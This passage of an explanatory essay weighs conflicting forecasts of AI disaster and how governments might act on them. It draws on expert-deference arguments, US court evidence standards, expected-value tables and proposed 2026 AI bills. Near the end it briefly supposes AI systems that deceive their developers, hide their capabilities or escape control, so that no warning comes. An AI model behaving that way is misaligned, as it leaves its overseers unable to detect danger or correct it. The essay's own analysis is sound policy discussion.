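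Others reply that forecasting the effects of AI takes knowledge of regulation and business as well as technology, and nobody has a proven record on all three. The lack of proven experts is a reason to trust one's own view less, too. They also think the argument is circular, because someone worried about AI judges superforecasters' reasoning by her own standards, finds it poor, and concludes that she needn't take their disagreement seriously.

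The near-term evidence only moderately favours the critics. If the AI results in the 2022 tournament favour the domain experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, someone who began with equal weights should put between 67% and 80% on the experts. The superforecasters would keep the remaining 20% to 33%, which is still substantial. This assumes that the results are relevant to disasters at all.

To justify ignoring superforecasters entirely, the critics need an argument like Goldman's about followers. If superforecasters would give a low probability of disaster whether the danger was large or small, then their low probability is no evidence that the danger is small. They might do this because they always start from how rarely new technologies have caused catastrophes. This could be true of some superforecasters, and it could equally be true of some worried forecasters, who might give a high probability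 whatever the danger was. A listener can look for signs of it by asking forecasters on both sides what would change their minds, and whether they have ever changed them much.

### Deferring to AI systems

The same problem arises when the forecaster is a machine. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that we should let the output of a reliable AI system replace our own reasons. The argument for this view is that mixing your opinion with the output of a more reliable source tends to make you less accurate than using that output alone. He rejects the view, partly because users often can't tell whether a system's output reflects what they know, and may assume that it does. He adds that AI systems give no signal of hesitation when they are likely to be wrong. This objection applies less to forecasting systems, which can indicate uncertainty by giving a probability near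 50%.

Lange thinks people should treat the output as one strong reason among others. They should defer by default to a system with demonstrated superiority, but withhold or reconsider this in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
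- The user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

When none of these applies, his rule is simply to defer, which in practice isn't far from the view he rejects.

At least the first two reasons apply to disasters caused by AI, since nobody has validated AI systems on such questions and the systems have underestimated AI progress much as people have. An employee with unpublished results would also have the fourth reason. Lange's default also applies only to systems that users can recognise as reliable. If an AI system were reliable about disasters but nobody could tell, a minister would have no more reason to follow it than to follow Ada.

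### Whether Ada should move towards Ben

Ada is a listener too, because she knows that Ben says 1%. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) distinguishes two ways of treating an adviser. You treat an adviser as a guru if you believe what you expect she would believe if she also had your evidence. If you think of her as a peer, you should give her conclusions the same weight as your own. Elga argues that denying this absurdly lets you compare your opinions with a peer's, assume in each disagreement that you were more likely to be right, and conclude that you are the better judge. That would be much like Roxanne checking her fuel gauge against its own readings.

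The fact that the 20% is Ada's own estimate doesn't make it more likely to be right. So if she regards Ben as a peer on disasters and thinks that one of them has the right figure, she should move to 10.5%. If she accepts that both may be unreliable, she should move to about 7%, like the minister.

She might deny that Ben is her peer. They disagree about so many questions that bear on the risk of disaster, such as whether AI systems will deceive people and whether companies will notice. She may therefore think his judgement is poor in this whole area. But Ben can say the same about her. Her reason for not treating him as a peer is only as good as her reasons for her views on those other questions, and she has no independent check on those either.

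A more externalist reply is that whoever has reasoned well should keep their estimate. If Ada has judged the evidence correctly, the evidence supports 20%, and Ben's mistake doesn't change that. The trust condition doesn't settle the matter because, as Dorst and colleagues point out, it is compatible with keeping one's estimate, with both people moving to the same figure, and with anything in between.

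The case for moving is that neither Ada nor Ben can tell which of them has reasoned well. Suppose the right figure is 20%. If both stay put, Ada's extra Brier penalty is zero and Ben's is about 0.036, an average of 0.018. If both move to 10.5%, each has a penalty of about 0.009. The averages are the same if the right figure is 1%. Moving halves the average penalty whoever is right, although it makes the better forecaster's estimate worse. Ada should stay at 20% if she knows that she is the better forecaster, but she has no way to know this.

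Ada and Ben should each publish the figure that their own reasoning gives, as well as their shared average of 10.5%. If they announce only the average, the minister may mistake their agreement for two independent judgements.

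## What policy may rest on

The minister now has Ada's 20%, Ben's 1% and their equally weighted average, 10.5%. Suppose the minister stops a company from releasing an AI model because of one of these figures. The company loses money, its customers go without the product, and both can ask why a number that nobody can check should count against them. Private people may act on whatever forecasts they like, but a government that uses its power over others may need a forecaster whose reliability it can show.

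### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) defend this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They discuss the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, but most of their argument applies to any unprecedented AI disaster. The argument is mainly about evidence. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting similar cases, calculating from a theory, or asking for trust in her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for extinction.

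Car insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting similar cases. The estimate might vary by 20% or so depending on which other drivers they count, which is good enough for insurance. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction by AI from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics for calculating the risk from AI.

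That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at about 0.1% or less.

They think track records can't settle the matter, partly because exaggerating small risks hardly worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine a forecaster F, who always gives the true probability, and a forecaster G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F would have to answer roughly a trillion questions to have a 95% chance of beating G's Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect G's fault.

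That conclusion is too strong. The figure is so large because F and G answer different questions, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference between them does. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events less likely than 1%, and about 80,000 questions would be enough, roughly 800 of them about such events. A test could include only those 800. But forecasting 800 rare events well in other fields would still be weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI disasters, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the case they care about.

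They also suspect that the published probabilities are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a 0% chance to something that happens, which pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. This last point is less worrying than it looks, because a forecaster who can't decide between 0.01% and 1% should report the average, about 0.5%. That is near the top of her range, but it is also the right figure for calculating an expected loss.

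Together, these arguments show that nobody can tell which forecasts of extinction are reliable. The essay's title makes the stronger claim that the forecasts are unreliable, and Ada could be a counterexample. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that a government can't use a reliable forecast if it can't recognise it as reliable.

### Being right and having the right to decide

Their essay also appeals to legitimacy, arguing that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification and shouldn't act "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject." A minister who relies on Ada's 20% must therefore be able to explain the figure to the public, and Ada has to supply that explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of justification on people who want restrictions, and they don't object to companies using the same forecasts for their own decisions.

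This is a separate claim, because a minister could have excellent evidence and still be unable to explain a decision to the public. An employee of an AI company might show the minister secret evidence that a disaster is likely. The objection about evidence would no longer apply, but the public would still have to take the minister's word for it.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues against Plato's idea that the wise should rule. Knowing what ought to happen doesn't give someone the right to make other people do it. Estlund's reply to such a person is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks political authority needs a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view, and people with qualified points of view will disagree about who is wise.

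So even if everyone could see that Ada is reliable, it wouldn't follow that anyone has to obey her. But Ada only gives advice, and an elected minister who takes it already has whatever authority elections confer. Estlund defends democracy partly because he thinks it tends to make better decisions than chance would. Ministers can take advice from forecasters under his argument, which only rules out government by them.

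Narayanan and Kapoor's principle is more demanding, since it limits the reasons an elected government may act on. It seems to count against leaving AI unrestricted as well as against restricting it, because reasonable people can also reject the belief that the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that only a restriction limits anyone's freedom. That answer works if a company doesn't limit people's freedom by exposing them to a serious risk, but many of those people would say it does.

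### Expert evidence in American courts

Judges regularly hear from experts whose claims they can't assess on the merits. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. The Court suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it.

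In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals at work, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received massive doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by "the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning the expert's unsupported word. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended in December 2023, requires whoever calls an expert to show that it is more likely than not that the testimony rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

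Ada probably couldn't testify that the chance of a disaster is 20%. She could tell the court what she has read, but the court would have to take her word for the step from there to 20%. A judge would have to exclude Ben's 1% for the same reason. The chicken-sexer can't explain her method either, but she might be allowed to testify because the hatchery can show how rarely she is wrong. The rule requires that somebody can demonstrate an expert's reliability, even if the expert doesn't understand it herself.

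When a judge excludes an opinion, the side that needed it usually loses. This is tolerable in an ordinary civil case, because making an innocent defendant pay is about as bad as leaving an injured plaintiff without compensation. American law sometimes requires less proof when the aim is to prevent harm. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to limit lead in petrol although the evidence of harm was uncertain, because Congress had told the agency to act against dangers as well as proven injuries. Whether a public body should accept only demonstrably reliable opinions seems to depend on what happens when it has none.

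### Not acting is also a bet

A minister who excludes both forecasts still has to decide whether to allow the model's release. Allowing it makes sense only if the risk is small enough, so a minister who does so is relying on some estimate of the risk, even if it is unwritten.

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, makes this point against Narayanan and Kapoor. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, she asks how much the risk would increase and what range they mean. Englander, who commented on their essay, adds that if forecasts are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor think, they can't be confident that restrictions would do harm. This seems the best reply to them. They could defend their advice with reasons instead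 of numbers, but then Ada may do the same.

Hickman's other arguments are less successful. She recalls that Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, while newspapers still disagreed about it. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example supports using probabilities, but it doesn't rebut Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that forecasting works in geopolitics.

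She also thinks numbers make disagreements clearer than words like "negligible", and one of her examples supports this in a way she may not have intended. In it, a person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because the possibility of an attack alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or ten in a million, to the overall risk. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said only that the risk was tiny and that a cyberattack would be worrying.

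Waiting for confirmation is especially risky when the confirmation would be the disaster itself. But if the minister acts early on Ada's forecast and no disaster follows, people won't know whether the precaution worked or Ben was right all along. Sarma and colleagues make the more general point that forecasts change the future they describe by attracting money, talent and regulators.

### When a precaution pays

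Suppose a precaution costs 5 and would avert a loss of 100. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 5%, since 5% of 100 is 5. If it cost 15, the probability would have to be above 15%.

| Probability the minister uses | Expected loss without the precaution | If the precaution costs 5 | If it costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's 20% | 20 | Act | Act |
| The 10.5% mixture | 10.5 | Act | Wait |
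| Ben's 1% | 1 | Wait | Wait |

How much would it be worth to learn who is reliable before deciding? Assume, as the mixture does, that it is either Ada or Ben with equal probability. If the minister learns that it is Ada, the best choice is to act and pay 5. If it is Ben, the best choice is to wait and expect to lose 1. The average is

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3

Without this information, the minister would act on the mixture and pay 5, so the information is worth 2. If acting costs 15, the average loss with the information is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 1 = 8. Without it, the minister would wait and expect to lose 10.5, so the information is worth 2.5.

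Learning whether Ada or Ben is reliable is most valuable, at 4.75, when the precaution costs 10.5 and taking it is exactly as good as skipping it under the mixture. If the precaution costs less than 1 or more than 20, Ada and Ben agree about what to do, so it doesn't matter which of them is reliable. The information is also worth less if both may be unreliable. With the earlier figures (an 18% chance that each is reliable, and a 5% risk if neither is), learning the truth is worth only about 0.7 at a cost of 5 and 0.9 at a cost of 15.

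The minister can act on Ada's forecast without being convinced by her. If the precaution costs 5, it is worth taking when the minister gives Ada's figure more than about 21% of the weight and Ben's the rest. If it costs 15, Ada's figure needs more than 74%. A fixed standard such as "more likely than not" would be too strict for the cheap precaution and too lenient for the expensive one.

The minister could postpone the cheap precaution until somebody has found out who is reliable. If the yearly risk is constant from the end of 2026 to 2040, Ada's figure implies a 1.6% chance of disaster for each year of delay. With equal weights, postponing is worthwhile only if the minister finds out within about 2.7 years, so the tournament results due in 2030 would come too late.

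All of this assumes that the precaution works. If it prevents the disaster only half the time, it has to cost less than half as much to be worthwhile at the same probability. The threshold for the cheap version rises to 10%, and the mixture barely justifies it. Sarma and colleagues complain that a forecast of 20% on its own gives a decision-maker little idea whether any particular action would change that probability. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the risk, a higher probability of disaster is not a reason to impose them.

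The size of the loss matters just as much. If it is 10,000 instead of 100, a precaution that costs 5 is worth taking if the probability is above 0.05%, so it is worth taking on Ben's forecast of 1% too. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes any probability of God's existence enough to justify belief. The comparison is fair when someone multiplies an astronomical loss by a probability close to zero. Ben's 1% isn't that close to zero, and people buy insurance against smaller risks.

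### Policies that lean less on identifying the expert

Sarma and colleagues suggest treating forecasts as scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could prepare for the early arrival of advanced AI in the same way. The minister could then use Ada's forecast as a description of something to prepare for. But choosing the scenarios still involves judging how likely they are. Governments don't prepare for an alien invasion, which would also be consequential, because they think it too unlikely. Planners would also struggle to divide a budget between scenarios without some view of the probabilities.

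Their review also recommends triggers, signs that would make a government reassess its plans. One is AI completing, without help, software projects that last several weeks. Another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Different policies need different triggers. A government can wait for actual job losses before helping workers, provided that it has already built the necessary programmes, but it should adapt security measures to AI systems' capabilities before companies release those systems.

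A good trigger can make the choice between Ada and Ben much less important. For the precaution that costs 15, suppose a warning would come in time before 70% of disasters, and a false warning would come in 10% of futures without a disaster. The table gives the expected cost of each policy.

| Policy | On Ada's 20% | On the 10.5% mixture | On Ben's 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 15 | 15 | 15 |
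| Never act | 20 | 10.5 | 1 |
| Act if the warning comes | 9.3 | 5.6 | 1.9 |

Waiting for the warning is the best policy under both Ada's figure and the mixture. Under Ben's figure, it costs only 0.9 more than never acting, so the minister could adopt it without deciding between the two figures.

The 70% is itself a forecast, since nobody has watched a series of AI disasters to see which signs came first. If the warning came in time for only 20% of disasters, this policy's expected loss would be 17.8 on Ada's figure, which is worse than acting now, and 10.1 on the mixture, which is hardly better than never acting. Someone who expects AI to deceive its developers may think there would be no warning at all. With triggers, people therefore have to settle who is right about the warning instead of who is right about the disaster. That may be easier for a misused model, whose dangerous abilities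 evaluators can test, than for a system that hides what it can do.

Other measures are worth having under almost any forecast. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends and forums for international coordination. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Englander replies that such policies should also help if the risk is high, which is a harder test to pass. If only an expensive restriction would prevent the disaster, a minister who has adopted every measure on the list must still decide whether to impose that restriction.

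One argument for doing more than this is that preparing too early only produces useful institutions too soon, while preparing too late could be catastrophic. Sarma and colleagues point out that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending. Premature rules may protect large companies from smaller rivals. They may also deter inventions, and nobody can count the ones that were never attempted.

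Reversible measures limit that kind of damage. A government can lift a delay on publishing a model's weights, the numbers that people need to run it, but it can't recall the weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. This favours delay when the two errors are otherwise about equally bad. This holds only if the government would actually lift the restriction and someone will learn something useful in the meantime. A six-month delay gives evaluators time to test a model, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Ada or Ben is right about 2040.

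### What the government would have to show

In late 2026, American legislators were considering several standards for how much evidence a government needs before it blocks an AI model. The most demanding came from the AI company Anthropic, whose draft bill Politico published on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

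The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it. In the calculation above, the court would then be counting the harm done by the precaution but not the loss it might prevent.

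The bills before Congress in early December were less demanding, judging by the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Basis for stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal court, on a petition from the Commerce Department | A foreseeable and imminent risk of a listed kind and size |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government | The model is dangerous, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
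| MONITOR Act | The government | An advanced model can't be released without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; it must also meet federal safety standards |

Ada's forecast would fail the test in Anthropic's draft even if the court fully believed it, because a 20% chance of disaster by 2040 isn't imminent. The word "imminent" matters as much as the burden of proof. In a policy framework from June, Anthropic (2026) had defined catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", which could cover a forecast like Ada's. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that a House draft from the same month also used "imminent", but only to set when outside auditors would have had to refer a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General.

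Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the company's draft bill by saying that the power to halt a model can be abused, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He agreed that the standard mustn't be so high that nobody uses the power, and compared it with emergency powers over workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should block first and argue afterwards. He adds that workplace safety law already allows something similar, since a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has had a chance to respond.

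Both concerns seem reasonable, and a law could require less evidence for a short block than for a lasting one. That would suit a dispute about what a particular model can do, which testing might resolve within weeks. But in the dispute between Ada and Ben, the government would have no better evidence when the block ran out.

When the evidence can't settle a dispute, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. Under Anthropic's draft, the company could release its model because Commerce couldn't show that Ada is right. Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, the government could withhold approval because the company couldn't show that Ben is right, depending on what the regulator asks for. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. The administration hadn't published its own framework when Conner (2026) examined it in October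 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, so the public couldn't tell what evidence it required.
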